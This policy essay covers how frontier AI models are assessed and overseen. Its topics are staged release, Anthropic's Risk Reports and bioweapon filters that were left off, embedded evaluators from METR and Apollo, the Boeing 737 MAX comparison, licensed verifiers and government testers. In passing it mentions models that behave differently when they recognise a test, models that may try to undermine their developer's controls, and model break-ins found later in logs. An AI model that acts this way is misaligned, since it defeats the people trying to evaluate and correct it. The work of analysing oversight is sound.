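In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and reviews the evidence before each one. The rule of three gives a rough idea of how big the steps should be. If no early user causes a particular harm and the developer then opens the model to k times as many people, there could still be up to about 3 × k cases. A tenfold increase could therefore bring up to about 30 cases, whether the first group had a thousand people or a million. Doubling the number of users limits this to about six, but a developer that started with 1,000 users would need about ten doublings to reach a million.

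Later users may cause more harm than early ones, because companies tend to give early access to people they trust. A developer can partly correct for this by paying skilled testers to act like malicious users at each stage.

If permission to use a model expires, the company must show that the model is still safe enough to keep using. But a late review could undermine this requirement. In Europe, regulators extend a pesticide's approval if they haven't finished reviewing it. An AI regulator would face even more pressure to extend permission if hospitals and banks depended on the model, as Collingridge's account of entrenchment would predict.

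A less drastic penalty for a late review would be easier to enforce. The model could return to its previous stage of release or lose its riskiest tools, while most customers kept using it.

Another problem with reviewing each model separately is that a yearly review would never take place if the developer replaced its best model every nine months. A review needs to cover the developer's models together, along with its safety practices.

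### Anthropic's recurring reports

Anthropic takes roughly this approach in its Risk Reports, which it published in February and August 2026. The August report covers models up to 15 July, including Model 2, which the company has no plans to release. Anthropic also included a section on how its safety framework had changed since the previous report, which helps readers tell whether new conclusions are due to changes in the models or in the framework.

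The second report made the first look too optimistic. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

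Anthropic later had one of its models search the affected conversations. The search flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, though it depends on the model having recognised dangerous requests.

A setting intended for internal use had switched off the logs as well as the filters, so the people who were supposed to check this traffic had no record of it. The February report came out while the filters were still off. When reviews rely on monitoring, a gap in the data should itself trigger a review, because anyone watching for alarms can mistake a missing log for one that recorded no problems. Reviewers can also send a harmless imitation of a dangerous request through every route into a model and check that the filters block it.

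METR reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. METR had much more access when reviewing the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

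Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers.

The review also came late. METR published it on 5 November, 113 days after the last date covered by the Risk Report on Anthropic's models. If METR's trend since 2024 continued, the longest time horizon would have grown about 2.4-fold over those 113 days. An early warning is much less useful if outsiders learn nearly four months later that it may have been due.

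Anthropic has since taken a step that could shorten the delay. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), the company began in October to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR can now follow the work as it happens instead of waiting for the next report.

### Continuous supervision

Some people think governments should go further and supervise AI companies continuously, as they do large banks. Peter Wills argued for supervision in a 2025 paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Large banks send their supervisors figures daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly. Supervisors can also demand documents, question staff and investigate further if an answer worries them.

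Periodic inspections of AI companies could miss incidents that unfold quickly. Suppose an incident lasts five days, roughly as long as the attack on Hugging Face, and inspectors spend one week at the company every three months. The chance that their visit overlaps with the incident is about 13 per cent ((5 + 7) ÷ 91). Otherwise, they might find it in the records later, but they couldn't help stop it. Companies can also prepare for an inspection if they know the date and the likely questions. Some of the worst risks may come from internal deployment, where there may be no release to prompt an inspection.

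Continuous supervision is expensive, which is why few industries have it. It would be easier to fund for frontier AI because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. Placing a team of 20 at each of five companies would take 100 people, and the government could charge the companies for them, as financial regulators often do. Finding 100 people with the right skills may be harder than paying for them, since AI companies want to hire the same people.

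Supervisors may also grow too close to the company. They work with its staff for years, may hope for a job there, and make many decisions in private. Financial and nuclear regulators try to prevent this by moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, making them wait before working for a company they supervised, and having outsiders review their decisions. A long waiting period would probably make supervisor jobs even harder to fill.

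Watching each company closely can also distract supervisors from what the companies have in common. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors examined banks one by one and paid too little attention to how one bank's failure could harm the others. Since then, they have more often examined the same problem in many banks at once. METR's May report similarly collected AI incidents from four developers and revealed a pattern that a supervisor at any one of them might have dismissed as a problem specific to that company.

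Periodic reviews of the whole system are useful even when continuous supervision is good. People who see a company every day may not notice a slow decline, because each week looks much like the one before. In the invented year of updates, a supervisor could have approved all six changes for sensible reasons and never asked whether the December model was acceptable. A full review requires somebody to answer that question, and publishing the answer lets outsiders dispute it, which they can't do if the supervisor only discusses it in private. The American nuclear regulator decided that its resident inspectors made such reviews unnecessary. An AI regulator would have less reason to be confident of that, because its supervisors would still be learning what to look for.

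## Who should carry out the assessment, and who should decide?

Someone has to carry out these reviews. AI developers now do most of the assessing themselves, and some hire or invite outside auditors to check their work. A licensed body that the developer didn't choose could do the checking instead, or the government could test models with its own staff, perhaps working inside the company. These arrangements differ in what the assessors can see, how much they know, how free they are to report bad news, and whether they can act on it:

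| Who assesses | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | Best knowledge of its own model | None | Can stop a model at once, but loses money by doing so |
| An auditor it hires or invites | Whatever the agreement allows | Often high, but few people have it | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Can publish findings, if the agreement allows it |
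| A licensed independent body | Whatever the law guarantees | Largely untested | Stronger if someone else assigns and pays it | Can refuse to verify the model |
| Government evaluators | The law can compel it | Depends on budget and pay | Free of the company, but exposed to politicians | The law can let them block a model |

The main argument for self-assessment is that the people who built a new model understand it best. American aviation regulators have long accepted a similar argument about aircraft.

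### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers help certify their own aircraft, under a programme required by Congress. Boeing employees carry out checks on the agency's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. Critics complained that this created a conflict of interest, Good Morning America reported.

In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, a new version of an aircraft from 1967. Its MCAS software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle of its nose against the airflow, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people.

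Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to this kind of fault within four seconds, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and concluded that the result could be "catastrophic", Fortune (2020) reported. Boeing didn't share this finding with the FAA, so the regulator lacked the company's evidence against an important safety assumption.

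The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed faulty assumptions, Boeing's secrecy and an FAA that had grown too close to the company. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) says FAA managers also overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request. Hiring more government engineers would not have helped much if their managers overruled them.

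Follow-up failed too. MCAS had misfired on the same aircraft the day before the Lion Air crash. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew how to switch it off, but the captain left this out of the maintenance entry, so the next crew didn't know. The crash rightly led an FAA office to review MCAS, but the model kept flying in the meantime. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes a draft of the review, which found that Boeing had met every requirement but implied that the assumptions about pilots' reaction times were wrong. Managers were still reading the draft when the second aircraft crashed.

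Congress kept the delegation programme but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. For critical systems, the FAA must now check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the related safety findings. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. The FAA approves each employee who acts on its behalf, and the law bans managers from interfering with those employees. This was a reasonable compromise, since the FAA couldn't have replaced Boeing's engineers quickly. But an expert panel created by the same law reported in 2024 that Boeing's arrangements still left room for retaliation against the employees acting for the FAA.

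### How similar is AI?

AI developers hold most of the evidence, face strong competition and largely decide which results a regulator sees. Their products can comply with the rules and still be dangerous, especially if the companies write their own standards, as the EU's Code of Practice allows. Developers also change their models through many small updates, much as Boeing built the 737 MAX as the twelfth variant of an old design.

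The comparison also makes the oversight of AI look stronger than it is in other ways. The FAA delegated powers that it already had, and it could ground the aircraft. No American agency licenses frontier models, so their developers do more of the assessment and decision-making than Boeing did, with less supervision. Aviation engineers also had decades of standards to work from. MCAS followed fixed rules, so anyone who knew them could have worked out what a faulty sensor would do, whereas an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. AI failures can also be harder to notice than a plane crash. Anthropic found some of its models' break-ins only by searching old records.

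The most useful lesson from the MAX is probably that an outside assessor needs to see the raw test results. An assessor who read only Boeing's conclusions would have had no reason to doubt the four-second figure.

### What outside testers can see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers can send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets testers examine all the model's internal workings and retrain it.

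Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of answering a request with a particular dangerous sentence. By the rule of three, a black-box tester would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A grey-box tester could calculate the probability of that sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words. But the tester would have to think of the sentence first, and the model might be able to give the same instructions in many other ways.

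Most outside testers have had black-box access for days rather than weeks. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Some other assessments have lasted more than 20 working days, which gives testers time to design new tests and repeat those that gave surprising results.

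With wider access, a tester could leak secrets or unintentionally carry ideas from one developer to another, and the developer's staff have to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms. That seems right for documents and short visits, but full access to a model's internals is a bigger security risk.

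Testers also need early access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which happened earlier in development. Apollo would benefit from more embedded evaluation, but the attack supports its argument.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is an example of embedded evaluation, in which outside assessors work inside the company. Six METR staff have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions.

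OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November. Under one of them, six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine its controls. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this access as "scoped", meaning that Apollo sees what it needs to answer agreed questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

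An assessor who can ask only questions agreed in advance may miss a problem that nobody expected. In Boeing's case, the assessor would have had to know about the 2012 test to ask for it.

Outside reviewers have had some influence even with limited access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, it saw a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. At the time, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the updated review described.

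The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

The point about authority is correct. The claim that METR isn't independent is harder to judge, because friendships can make people lenient without their noticing. But METR published its November finding about the early warning threshold, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only to please the company.

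### Auditors hired under the White House commitments

It is still unclear who will qualify as an outside auditor under the White House commitments, what standard the auditors will apply, what they will see and whether they will publish anything. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

Some companies' existing arrangements may be enough to meet the pledge, which could leave them little new to do before the 31 December deadline. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", and OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of meeting its commitments.

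A company that chooses its own auditor can get an unsafe model approved even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. A company that quietly tried five would have a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one approval. Auditors who want repeat business also have a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take risky securities to another credit rating agency if one refused to give them a top rating.

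### Licensed verifiers

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating paying for an assessment from choosing who does it. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and an administrator independent of them would assign a licensed verifier to each assessment. The American body that oversees company auditors collects compulsory fees in a similar way. Verifiers couldn't sell advice to the companies they check, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about access.

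They also want verifiers to be able to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Otherwise a company could benefit more from hiding a bad result than from sharing it. The researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they may gain from a larger market for verification, but their design would limit how verifiers earn money.

No state has done all of this. Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but its law doesn't create a licence for the auditors. California passed a law in September 2026 to license verifiers but doesn't require any developer to use one. The value of a licence also depends on the quality of the tests behind it, and Kalkar and colleagues concede that neither the standards nor the institutions to certify evaluators exist yet.

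Researchers have begun to test methods for third-party assessment. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that combines interviews with staff, a scoring guide for good practice and a standard report. The researchers applied it to a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about the method. They found problems specific to each system, and early evidence suggested that the method was usable. But they ran the trials themselves, on systems far simpler than a frontier model, and they call for larger and longer studies.

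*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for frontier developers, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells auditors to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. The two highest levels aren't yet technically feasible, so even a well-designed licensing system would for now have to trust developers to some extent. The paper's many co-authors include people from METR and Apollo, as well as Dean Ball, who opposed impact assessments for general-purpose models. They don't necessarily agree with everything in it, but the list suggests that outside auditing appeals to some people who dislike other kinds of regulation.

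### Government testers

A government can compel access and block a product, which no private auditor can do. But it may lack staff, and its own testers may come under pressure.

The US government has renamed the Commerce Department's testing unit, CAISI, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November the center had no permanent head and was still not publishing its research.

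Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

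Nothing in these reports shows that anyone changed a test result, but outsiders would struggle to detect a change while the centre publishes nothing. A legal duty to publish results on a set date would help, as would a director whom the president couldn't easily dismiss. Neither would remove political pressure. Nuclear regulators have fixed terms, but a presidential order still set deadlines for their licensing work.

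### What to publish

Environmental law relies on outsiders to read impact studies and object to them. An AI assessment is harder to publish in full because it may contain trade secrets, such as how a company trained its model, or details that would help an attacker, such as a request that gets past the model's filters.

One solution is redaction, in which the company or a regulator removes the sensitive parts. The main drawback is that readers can't assess the removed material, and a company may be tempted to call embarrassing evidence confidential. METR therefore had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction powers and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. OpenAI can ask Apollo for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it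 or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can report that.

These rules let people see when information has been withheld, but the company still has a large say in what stays secret. An arbitrator with access to the full text could decide instead.

Under confidential filing, a regulator receives the whole assessment, as Europe's AI Office does with Model Reports. This protects secrets better than publication, but it works only if officials have the time and skill to find mistakes without help from outside scientists. A collection of full reports from every leading developer would also attract spies.

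Public summaries are cheap and safe, but the writer can leave out the most important doubt. Kalkar and colleagues propose a fixed format that states what the assessors tested, what they found and the limits of the result. The regulator would get the full report, and policymakers would get anonymous findings from many assessments, which could reveal faults common to several companies.

The public can also contribute before testing starts. Developers could publish which risks they plan to study, what evidence would count as failure and how much risk they consider acceptable. People could comment on all of this without seeing the test questions.

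### Who should decide?

Assessors can use their expertise to estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, but they can't use it to determine how much of that risk the public should accept. Kalkar and colleagues likewise don't want verifiers to decide which risks need regulation.

In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and 19 other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for binding standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. The incidents of 2026 support this, since much of what the public knows about them came from the companies' own disclosures.

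Opponents of government control worry that officials could block a model to punish a critic or help a favoured company. The government's sudden restriction of two Anthropic models in June, whatever the reasons for it, makes this a practical concern. Published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal would reduce the risk.

Another fear is that regulation will protect the largest companies. A $5 million audit would cost 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer that brings in $5 billion, but 10 per cent for one that brings in $50 million. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *RTFB* that two new California bills place their main restrictions only on frontier companies, which would therefore be at a disadvantage. This answers the concern well for companies that stay small, but a growing company would still face a large new cost when it crossed the threshold. The biggest developers also have the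 most staff to spare for influencing the standards.

Developers should do most of the testing of their models, because they can do it earliest and in most detail. Outsiders know less about the models, as those who trust only developers to assess them argue, but this is partly because outsiders have seen so little of them. Developers have a much weaker claim to decide whether the results are good enough, since other people bear most of the risk.

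One of the California bills, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), would change who appoints the evaluators. Introduced on 7 December, it would have the state assign embedded evaluators to large developers and allow a state office to issue emergency orders. This would answer Gyges's main objection, because a company couldn't end the arrangement after a bad report. The evaluators could investigate while the state office decided whether to stop a model, and elected politicians would be answerable for that office.
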